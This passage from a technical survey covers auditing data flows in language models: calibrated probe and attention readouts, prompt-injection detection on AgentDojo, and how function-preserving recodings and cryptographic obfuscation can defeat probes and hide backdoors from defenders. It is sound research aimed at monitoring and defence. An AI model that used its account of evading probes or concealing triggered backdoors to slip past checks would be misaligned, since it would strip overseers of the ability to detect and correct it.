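Suppose an auditor has labelled calls from 199 repository families and draws one true flow from each. The rule takes 1% of (199 + 1), which is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. If the three lowest scores are -1.2, -0.9 and -0.8, the threshold is -0.9. If four placeholders that do not reach the output score -6.7, -3.1, -1.5 and 0.2, the method prunes the three below -0.9, or 75% of the spurious flows.

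A second method might give low scores to some true flows because the model was confident. If it gave all four placeholders the same scores as the first method, but its second-lowest score for a true flow were -5, it would prune only the placeholder at -6.7. With the same limit on misses, the first method would prune 75% of the spurious flows and the second would prune 25%.

The researchers randomly split the new repository families in half, calibrated on one half and tested on the other, and averaged the results over 1,000 splits. Sightline pruned 65.6% of spurious flows on Qwen3-8B, 61.6% on Gemma, 58.5% on Granite and 43.9% on Nemotron. The hidden-state probe pruned 18.8% to 24.2%, the removal and replacement methods pruned 13.2% to 22.2%, and GIF over 32 tokens pruned 0.6% to 12.1%.

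If 130 of 1,000 placeholders do not reach the output, Sightline would clear about 85 of them at its rate on Qwen3-8B. The hidden-state probe would clear about 31 at the top of its range. An auditor using either would still have false flows left and would lose a few true ones.

Calibration also changed the ranking of the methods. Replacement came second on Macro-F1, but the best rival in this test used attention on every model, with figures ranging from 22.4% to 37.7%. A method can do well on Macro-F1 by separating most flows from most non-flows, yet still prune little, because the calibrated threshold depends on the lowest scores among true flows.

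The result also held when the threshold was calibrated on the old batch, with Sightline pruning 43.8% to 60.1% of the spurious flows in the new batch. The calibration part of the old batch had only 152 to 155 repository families, so the rule set the threshold at the lowest score. One badly scored flow could therefore keep a method from pruning much, and the replacement method pruned only 0.3% on Granite and 0.4% on Nemotron.

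The 1% limit applies only on average, so misses can concentrate in one kind of call. In a separate analysis with a 5% limit, Sightline missed 10.1% of true flows among Qwen3-8B's most confident outputs, and GIF missed 27.4%. Setting a separate threshold for each confidence level solved this problem at the 1% limit, and Sightline still pruned 42.5% to 61.0% of spurious flows.

### Why the hidden-state probe fell behind

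Sightline is itself a frozen linear readout, and the theory does not certify its individual decisions, so these results do not show that program analysis beats probes. The two readouts differ in their inputs: a hidden state belongs to one position, whereas an attention weight belongs to a pair of positions, because the network has already compared the query at one with the key at the other. A linear readout of attention can therefore use a comparison that a probe of hidden states would have to compute.

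The limit on additive scores does not explain the probe's shortfall, because its inputs include products. If x and y are the pooled vectors for the placeholder and the output, the products allow the probe to learn a score of the form

$$\sum_k b_k\, x_k\, y_k .$$

This is a bilinear score restricted to matching coordinates. It can solve the crossed pattern of two independent chains if both ends of a chain use the same coordinate. Unlike a low-rank bilinear probe, it would miss a match between features stored in different coordinates.

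Pooling may have been a larger handicap. If one word in a 200-word document determines the answer, it contributes only 1/200 of the average when the probe averages over all the words. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from its hidden states. A plain linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, while a probe that learned which tokens to weight most heavily was right 87.98%. The second probe reached only 28.24% when trained on random labels, so its extra flexibility alone does not explain the difference. The task was different, but the gap shows how much a result can depend on the choice of probe.

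The probe may also have used the wrong layers. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examined a transformer doing arithmetic and blocked attention from the output positions to the position of one input digit. Intermediate results were easiest to decode from that digit's position in the later layers, but the output depended mainly on information read from that position in the earliest layer. A probe restricted to a middle layer and the last layer could miss such an early transfer.

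Keeping each head's contribution separate might also help a probe of activations. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to classify relations in four models. The probes worked better on each head's own contribution to the hidden state than on the combined attention output or the MLP layer states. These contributions include the content a head passes on, which attention weights leave out.

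Overfitting is another possibility. Hidden states in Qwen3-8B have 4,096 entries, so two pooled vectors and their product from each of two layers give the probe about 24,600 inputs, compared with 4,781 training pairs. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting, but the probe could still have learned features of the old projects' subject matter. Its score on unseen calls from the old batch would help distinguish this kind of overfitting from a lack of information in the hidden states.

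For these reasons, 70.0 to 72.1 is a fair score for one reasonable probe, but a poor estimate of the best score a probe could get from the hidden states.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Studies of hallucination have compared hidden states with attention on a related question, whether the passage supplied with the prompt supports part of an answer. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear classifier to how each head divided its attention between the prompt and newly generated text. In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) used the total attention each head paid to the passage (the passage's reading mass). Both teams used Llama-2-7B, took labels from GPT-4o and scored eight tokens at a time. The AUROCs below are for classifiers fitted on question answering.

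| Study | Input to the classifier | Same data set | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Chuang and colleagues | Attention balance | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Matys and colleagues | Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.946 | 0.603 and 0.623 |
| Matys and colleagues | Attention to the passage | 0.799 | 0.670 and 0.710 |

Hidden states did better than attention features on the data set used for fitting and worse on a new task. This supports the view that overfitting held back the hidden-state probe in the placeholder experiment, where all the test repositories were new. However, the model is old and the pattern has exceptions. When Chuang and colleagues classified whole passages marked in advance, hidden states transferred about as well as attention, and slightly better from summaries to questions (0.847 against 0.820). When Matys and colleagues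 retrained the attention-balance classifier on summaries, it fell to about 0.52 on questions. So only some attention features have the advantage in transfer.

It is less clear whether attention or gradient methods work better. Štorek and colleagues found that GIF clearly outperformed RTBAS in their own tests, whereas RTBAS did better in the placeholder experiment. They ran six models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden instructions meant to hijack them, and ranked the input tokens by their influence on each tool call. They used the share of injected text among the top tokens to detect successful attacks. The average AUROC was 0.75 for GIF and 0.56 for RTBAS with the top five tokens, and 0.91 and 0.84 with the top 50.

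Xu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, replaying the tool calls of a Qwen3-8B agent. Sightline detected calls that carried out an attack with an AUROC of 0.846, while GIF, RTBAS and the other five methods scored between 0.447 and 0.736. Of the two teams, one ranked individual tokens and the other scored the whole injected block. Each team also wrote its own version of its competitors' methods and found its own method best, so a comparison by a third team would be stronger evidence than either study.

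### Using one model to analyse another's calls

A readout with a fixed weight for each head, such as Sightline's, cannot be reused unchanged on another model, because heads in the same position do not necessarily have the same function. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the attention balance of a head in one model was almost unrelated to that of the head in the same position in the other (correlation 0.04).

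Attention readouts can still transfer between models if they are designed to. Chuang and colleagues used linear regression to translate the heads of a larger Llama-2 model into those of the 7B version. The classifier fitted to the smaller model then worked on the larger one without retraining, though less accurately than a classifier fitted to the larger model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed a monitor whose score does not depend on the order of the heads within a layer, and it could detect hallucinations in models it had not been fitted to.

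The attention of closed models is not available, so Xu and colleagues gave the recorded prompt and output to an open model and applied that model's own readout to its attention. Qwen3-8B scored 84.9 on Granite's calls, 85.3 on Gemma's and 83.2 on Nemotron's. The three models' own readouts had scored 84.1, 86.7 and 81.1 on the same calls.

This is convenient for auditors, but it changes what the experiment can show about internal flow. Qwen3-8B took no part in producing Granite's output, so its attention cannot reflect anything specific to Granite's computation. It can reflect only a relation between the prompt and the output that another model can infer from the text. The readout may therefore be recovering a represented dependence in the recorded call.

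The labels have the same limitation, because the labellers also saw only text. For example, a model might reject a job application because of the applicant's postcode and return only the word "no". If the application also lacked a required qualification, a labeller would probably attribute the decision to that. The label for the placeholder holding the postcode would then be wrong, and a readout that agreed with it would be scored as correct even though it missed a hidden flow.

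A readout of Qwen3-8B's attention scored higher than the model's own answers. When the researchers asked the model the labellers' question directly, it answered yes for over 98% of the pairs, and its Macro-F1 was about 50. The attention readout scored 86.0 on its own calls. But the readout had thousands of labelled examples and the prompted model had none, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of using the model's attention.

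Some audits don't use a model's internals. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that traces flows through an agent's logs. The tool first checks whether a source and a later tool call have similar meanings. If they don't, it replaces the source with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still make the call. It also records what the agent saves to memory, so it can follow a document from one session to another, which a readout of a single call cannot do. On 400 scenarios that the researchers built themselves, the tool had an F1 of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for an earlier method that tracks security labels.

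A stricter test of readouts for internal flow would take its labels from interventions on the model that produced the output. Researchers could vary the postcode many times, keep the rest of the application fixed and record whether the verdict ever changed. If the model's own attention or hidden states predicted those changes better than another model's did, they would contain information about the computation that is not available from the text alone.

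## When a network is recoded without changing its function

A probe reads a network's activations, which the network's input-output function does not determine. Engineers can change the weights so that the hidden states hold different numbers while every output stays the same. This recoding can completely change a probe's score, even though each input still affects the output in the same way.

### Rotating two hidden units

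Suppose that a layer has two units, which hold independent values s and p, each equal to 1 or -1 with equal probability. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads s perfectly. An engineer now rotates the layer by an angle φ, so that the units hold

$$h'_1 = s\cos\varphi - p\sin\varphi, \qquad h'_2 = s\sin\varphi + p\cos\varphi,$$

and builds the opposite rotation into the next layer's weights. The two rotations cancel, so the rest of the network computes exactly what it did before.

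A fixed probe still reads only the first unit, but a refitted probe can recover s exactly with the weights (cos φ, sin φ).

| Rotation | First unit now holds | AUROC, fixed probe | AUROC, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | s | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71(s - p) | 0.875 | 1 |
| 90° | -p | 0.5 | 1 |
| 180° | -s | 0 | 1 |

At 90 degrees, the fixed probe reads a value that has nothing to do with s. At 180 degrees, it ranks every case backwards.

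The same holds for any invertible matrix A, because

$$w\cdot h = (A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ah),$$

so every linear probe has an exact counterpart in the new coordinates. Whether refitting finds it can depend on the penalty for large weights. A rotation does not change the length of w, but if the recoding divides a unit by 1,000, the counterpart needs a weight 1,000 times larger on that unit, and a strong penalty would suppress it. Rescaling each unit to a standard spread before fitting would solve this particular problem.

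An auditor who has both versions of the network can convert the old probe directly, without new labels. Running both versions on the same prompts gives pairs of states h and Ah. If each state has 4,096 numbers, 4,096 linearly independent pairs determine A, which the auditor can then use to convert the probe.

### Changes that transformers and ReLU layers allow

Many transformers use RMSNorm, which rescales each hidden state to a standard length before the next component reads it. Rotations don't change lengths, so an engineer can rotate the whole residual stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses such rotations to compress language models, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses them to prepare models for 4-bit arithmetic. Models with LayerNorm also subtract the average of each state's entries, which treats one direction differently from the rest. According to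 *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), engineers can still rotate these models if they first rewrite them in RMSNorm form. A company that compresses a model this way could therefore break a fixed probe of the residual stream before deleting or rounding any weights.

Each attention head has further freedom of its own. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the rule for queries and keys, which is that any invertible change to the queries can be cancelled by a matching change to the keys:

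$$(A\,W_Q h_t)\cdot(A^{-\top}W_K h_i) = (W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_i).$$

The simplest case is doubling every query and halving every key. Models that mark position by rotating queries and keys allow fewer such changes. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that doubling and halving still works in these models, but any extra rotation must turn fixed pairs of coordinates separately. Values can be recoded more freely, because the head only averages them and then applies its output weights. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) applies any invertible matrix to the values and its inverse to the output weights, but warns that rounding can make the match inexact in stored models.

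The changes inside a head do not affect the residual stream, so they matter only to probes of queries, keys or values. Neither these changes nor rotating the residual stream affects the attention weights, so Sightline, the attention readout from the placeholder experiment, would give the same scores after any of them. Swapping two heads would distort its scores, because it has a fixed weight for each head.

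ReLU layers are much less flexible. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that the only linear changes that can pass through a ReLU are reordering the units and multiplying them by positive numbers. For example, rotating (1, -1) by 90 degrees and then applying ReLU gives (1, 1), but applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the same rotation turns into (0, 1).

Even these changes can make a fixed probe fail. In network A, where the hidden layer holds p, s and s again, a probe of the second unit recovers s. Swapping the first two units, along with their connections, makes the same probe read p, and its AUROC for s falls from 1 to 0.5. Multiplying the second unit by 0.1 instead leaves the AUROC at 1, but a probe with its threshold at 0.5 would never detect when s is 1.

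Recoding can also distort analyses of the computation. In the earlier example of the two rotated units, suppose the network outputs s, where s is 1 and p can be anything from -1 to 1. In the original coordinates, interval analysis gives an output of exactly 1. After a 45-degree rotation, each unit ranges from 0 to √2, and the analysis gives an output from 0 to 2. The analysis is still sound, but it now shows a flow from p that doesn't exist. Zonotopes would avoid this error because every operation here is linear.

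Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, found a similar problem with scores that engineers use to decide which attention heads to remove. Doubling a head's queries and halving its keys leaves the model's predictions unchanged but changes the gradients of the head's weights, which can change the ranking of heads. In one test on a sentiment classifier, Kim removed 22 heads from each of two versions that made identical predictions. The rankings differed on four of the heads, and the pruned models had accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%. When Kim put each pair of weights into a standard balanced form before computing the scores, the same heads were selected for removal from both versions in every test.

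The GIF measure of Štorek and colleagues does not use weight gradients. Rotations do not affect it, because its noise is equal in every direction, but changes of scale do. If an engineer doubles the embeddings and everything that later layers add to the residual stream, RMSNorm cancels the change and the output stays the same. Noise of the original size is now half as large relative to the vectors, so for small noise the measured flow falls to about a quarter of its previous value. Comparing bit counts between models is therefore risky.

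### Probe families that survive a change of coordinates

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ask which kinds of probe would give equivalent results for two models with the same outputs. They start at the last hidden layer, where a matrix Λ turns the hidden state γ into a score for each possible token. Suppose that a second model always gives the same scores:

$$\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x) = \Lambda\gamma(x) \quad\text{for every input } x.$$

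If the states have the same number of dimensions d in both models, the first model's states span all d dimensions, and both matrices have rank d, then Λ∗ has a left inverse L. Multiplying both sides of Λγ(x) = Λ∗γ∗(x) by L gives γ∗(x) = LΛγ(x), so one model's final states are an invertible linear function of the other's. If the final layer can add constants, the states can also shift by a constant vector.

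Lee and Kondor conclude that a probe family should be closed under such changes, meaning that each probe's counterpart in the new coordinates is also in the family. They also require the family to be simple, in the sense that each probe is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite list. They prove that, apart from the trivial family that always returns zero, the only continuous families that meet both requirements are polynomials up to some chosen degree. Linear probes with a constant term are degree 1, and probes that can multiply two activations are degree 2.

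The theorem depends heavily on its second requirement, simplicity. Probes with ten hidden ReLU units are also closed under these changes, because the probe's first layer can absorb any change of coordinates. They fail the simplicity requirement because adding two of them can require 20 units. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such probes depend on the coordinates. The objection to them is still that they can do too much of the computation themselves.

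The result does count against probes limited to certain products. Rotating two units by 45 degrees turns the single term h₁² into half of (h₁' + h₂')², which expands to three terms. In one of Lee and Kondor's experiments, the target was a quadratic function of 64 numbers. Under 20 random changes of coordinates, a full quadratic probe converted to the new coordinates reproduced its original scores to within about 10⁻¹¹. A probe limited to the 50 products that had mattered most in the original coordinates had an average R² of -18.3, meaning its squared errors were about 19 times those of always guessing the mean.

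This affects the hidden-state probe that Xu and colleagues compared with Sightline, because it multiplies only matching entries of the placeholder's vector x and the output's vector y. After a 45-degree rotation, x₁y₁ becomes

$$\tfrac12\,(x'_1+x'_2)(y'_1+y'_2),$$

which includes products of entries that do not match. Rotating the models before the experiment could therefore have changed the probe's score, even with refitting. A bilinear probe of limited rank avoids the problem, because changing coordinates never increases its rank.

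Stability doesn't make a probe easy to fit. Lee and Kondor tested whether probes of three Pythia language models could detect if a subject and a verb agree in number. They scored each word with 30 linear probes. A weighted sum of the two words' scores gave an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.755, and including one product of two weighted sums raised it to 0.901 to 0.955. Linear and bilinear probes of the full hidden states did 20 to 32 points worse than the method with the product, although the bilinear probes could also multiply features of the two words.

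The researchers also moved probes between models that are not recodings of each other. They fitted probes for five concepts, including toxicity and sentiment, to Qwen-2.5-7B, and used unlabelled texts to align its activations with Mistral-7B's. AUROCs ranged from 0.791 to 0.976 on Qwen and from 0.669 to 0.972 on Mistral. When the target was a randomly initialised model, they ranged from 0.511 to 0.632. Linear alignment can therefore recover much of the probes' performance even between separately trained models, although the AUROC for jailbreaking fell from 0.974 on Qwen to 0.669 on Mistral.

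Lee and Kondor's argument is exact only at the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, two networks with the same function can differ in ways that no linear map can undo.

### The same function in a nonlinear code

Network B holds a random bit r and the masked value m = s XOR r, and outputs s. Another network, C, also outputs s, but its hidden layer holds s and r directly. The recoding from C to B is invertible, since XORing m with r gives back s, but it is not linear.

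| Question | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|
| Output | s | s |
| Non-interference with s secret and r public | No | No |
| Non-interference with r secret and s public | Yes | Yes |
| AUROC for s, linear probe of the hidden layer | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUROC for s, probe that can multiply two units | 1 | 1 |

Refitting the linear probe to network B doesn't help, so a negative result from a linear probe depends on how the layer encodes information as well as on what information it contains.

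Allowing the probe one product is not enough if an engineer masks s with more than one random bit. With k mask bits, the probe would need a polynomial of degree k + 1 to classify every case correctly. Lee and Kondor found a similar pattern in versions of a parity task that required degrees 2 to 8. Polynomials one degree too low did no better than chance, while those of the right degree scored between 0.985 and 0.995. For a state of 4,096 numbers, a full polynomial probe has about 8.4 million coefficients at degree 2 and 11.5 billion at degree 3. The network itself can remove the masks one at a time with little computation.

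Network B does have to unmask s in order to output it, and its ReLU unit supplies the missing product. But a network can sometimes use a masked value without ever unmasking it. To compute s AND t, it can use the identity

$$(m \text{ XOR } r) \text{ AND } t = (m \text{ AND } t) \text{ XOR } (r \text{ AND } t),$$

and work on m and r separately until the last step. *Representation biases* (2025) discusses the extreme form of this idea, homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to carry out any calculation on encrypted numbers and obtain an encrypted answer. Someone who inspected every intermediate step without the key would find only encrypted values.

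Nonlinear codes can arise without anyone designing them. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing the usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In one case, the model answered correctly about 95% of the time, but a linear probe of the same hidden states was right only about 20% of the time. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. With other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern and the linear probe succeeded.

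Saurez and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers have less freedom to use such codes, because their output layer and the value-output step of attention are linear. They prove that a feature that such a step can decode must lie in the same directions in every context. This is a good reason to expect linear probes to work for many features. However, the proof applies only to linearly decodable features. A data dependence that only the nonlinear MLP layers use could still have a code like network B's.

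### Hiding how a circuit works

Cryptographers have a much stronger way to recode a computation. An indistinguishability obfuscator takes a circuit, a program made of logic gates, and produces a scrambled circuit with the same behaviour. If two circuits of equal size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can determine which of them a scrambled circuit came from. Barak and colleagues began the study of such obfuscators in 2001, and Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one in 2021 that is secure under well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

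Suppose an engineer writes networks B and C as circuits, makes them the same size and obfuscates both. At the scale where the guarantee applies, no efficient probe could tell which obfuscated circuit came from the network that stored s directly. But anyone can run either circuit on its four inputs and find that the output is always s. Obfuscation hides a function only if the function is hard to work out from its outputs.

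### Detecting a planted behaviour

An auditor may also be unsure whether a recoded network computes the same function as the original. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing cannot settle this for ReLU networks, because for any finite set of test inputs (the "probes" of the title), two different networks with three hidden units each can agree on all of them. Testing could therefore miss a backdoor, a change that makes the network behave differently on a rare input called the trigger.

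Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a defender can catch a backdoor as it activates. Their results are theorems about a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a function f with yes-or-no outputs and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a function f*, which must disagree with f on the trigger and may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
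4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must tell which.

The defender can inspect the function's full description, as an auditor can inspect a network's weights. The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could make the two cases look identical, so no defender could do better than guessing.

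With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of possible functions is. This flexibility is measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The best defender's probability of failure is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, up to a maximum of one half. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the defender fails with a probability of around one in a million. The defender can achieve this by repeatedly using examples to predict what a typical function in the class would output for the suspicious input, then taking a vote among the predictions.

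That defence takes exponential time in general, but an efficient one exists whenever efficient learning is possible. Christiano and colleagues prove that the reverse does not hold, and give decision trees as a natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a random one follows a particular path of d questions with probability 2⁻ᵈ. For a backdoor to affect at most one input in a million, the trigger's paths through the original and altered trees must total at least 20 questions, so at least one path has ten or more. A random input rarely follows such a long path in a small tree. The defender therefore only needs to check the path's length, which requires examining how the tree reached its answer.

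For logical formulas, however, rewriting can defeat a simple check of this kind. The following two formulas always give the same answer:

```
(a AND b AND c) OR (c AND d)
(((a OR (b AND d)) AND b) OR (c AND d)) AND c
```

The backdoored formulas differ from the harmless formula "c AND d" only when a, b and c are true and d is false. In a version with 21 inputs, the first form contains a part that is true for about one random input in a million, so a monitor could raise an alarm whenever that part becomes true. After the second kind of rewriting, every gate receives each possible combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so no single gate shows anything unusual when the backdoor activates.

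The strongest negative result concerns general circuits of reasonable size. If indistinguishability obfuscators and functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse both exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The altered version contains a "punctured" key, which works for every input except the trigger, and the attacker stores the wrong answer for the trigger separately.

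The proof uses an intermediate version that has the punctured key but stores the right answer. This version computes the same function as the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Replacing the right answer with the wrong one is also undetectable, because the correct output for the trigger looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. A defender who could detect the backdoor could therefore break either the obfuscator or the key.

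ReLU networks can imitate these circuits gate by gate. On bits, ReLU(a + b - 1) computes AND and 1 - a computes NOT. The theorem therefore also covers networks, and it applies to every efficient inspection method, whether the method fits a probe or analyses the weights. Exhaustive analysis could still find the backdoor, but it would take far too long. A fast analysis can remain sound only by reporting many possible flows that don't exist, for much the same reason that exact non-interference is hard to check.

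### What a recoding can remove

Nappa (2026), in *Endogenous Interpretation*, argues that a transformation which preserves a program's behaviour redistributes the underlying computation over other states and steps rather than removing it. The working paper is about software, not neural networks, and it proposes experiments but doesn't run them. Its argument also fits network B, where no unit on its own encodes s any longer, but m and r together still determine it.

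Nappa limits this claim to what the observed behaviour requires. For example, an engineer could delete both copies of s from network A without changing the network's function, and a probe's AUROC for s would fall from 1 to 0.5. Recoding can therefore entirely remove a represented dependence that the output doesn't need.

Even if a recoded network still contains a computation, recovering it may be impossible in practice. Nappa expects analysts to succeed against ordinary obfuscation because a program has to run on a real processor, which limits the forms it can take. The paper excludes cryptographic obfuscation, where a compact description exists but finding it would require breaking the encryption.

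### Ordinary training and the worst case

These theorems show that some networks defeat every efficient inspection, but they don't show that training tends to produce such networks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. *Representation biases* suggests that one reason for trained networks to use simpler codes is that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses. The division experiment shows that training can nevertheless produce a code that a linear probe mostly fails to read. Researchers have also trained models to make activation probes fail, so a probe that works on an ordinary model may not work on one trained to evade it.

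The defender in the theorem also has less information than a real auditor might have. In the cryptographic example, a defender with the original key could compute the correct answer for the trigger and see that the altered function gives a different one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to a model's training data and training process might help in a similar way, but leave open whether it would make detection feasible.
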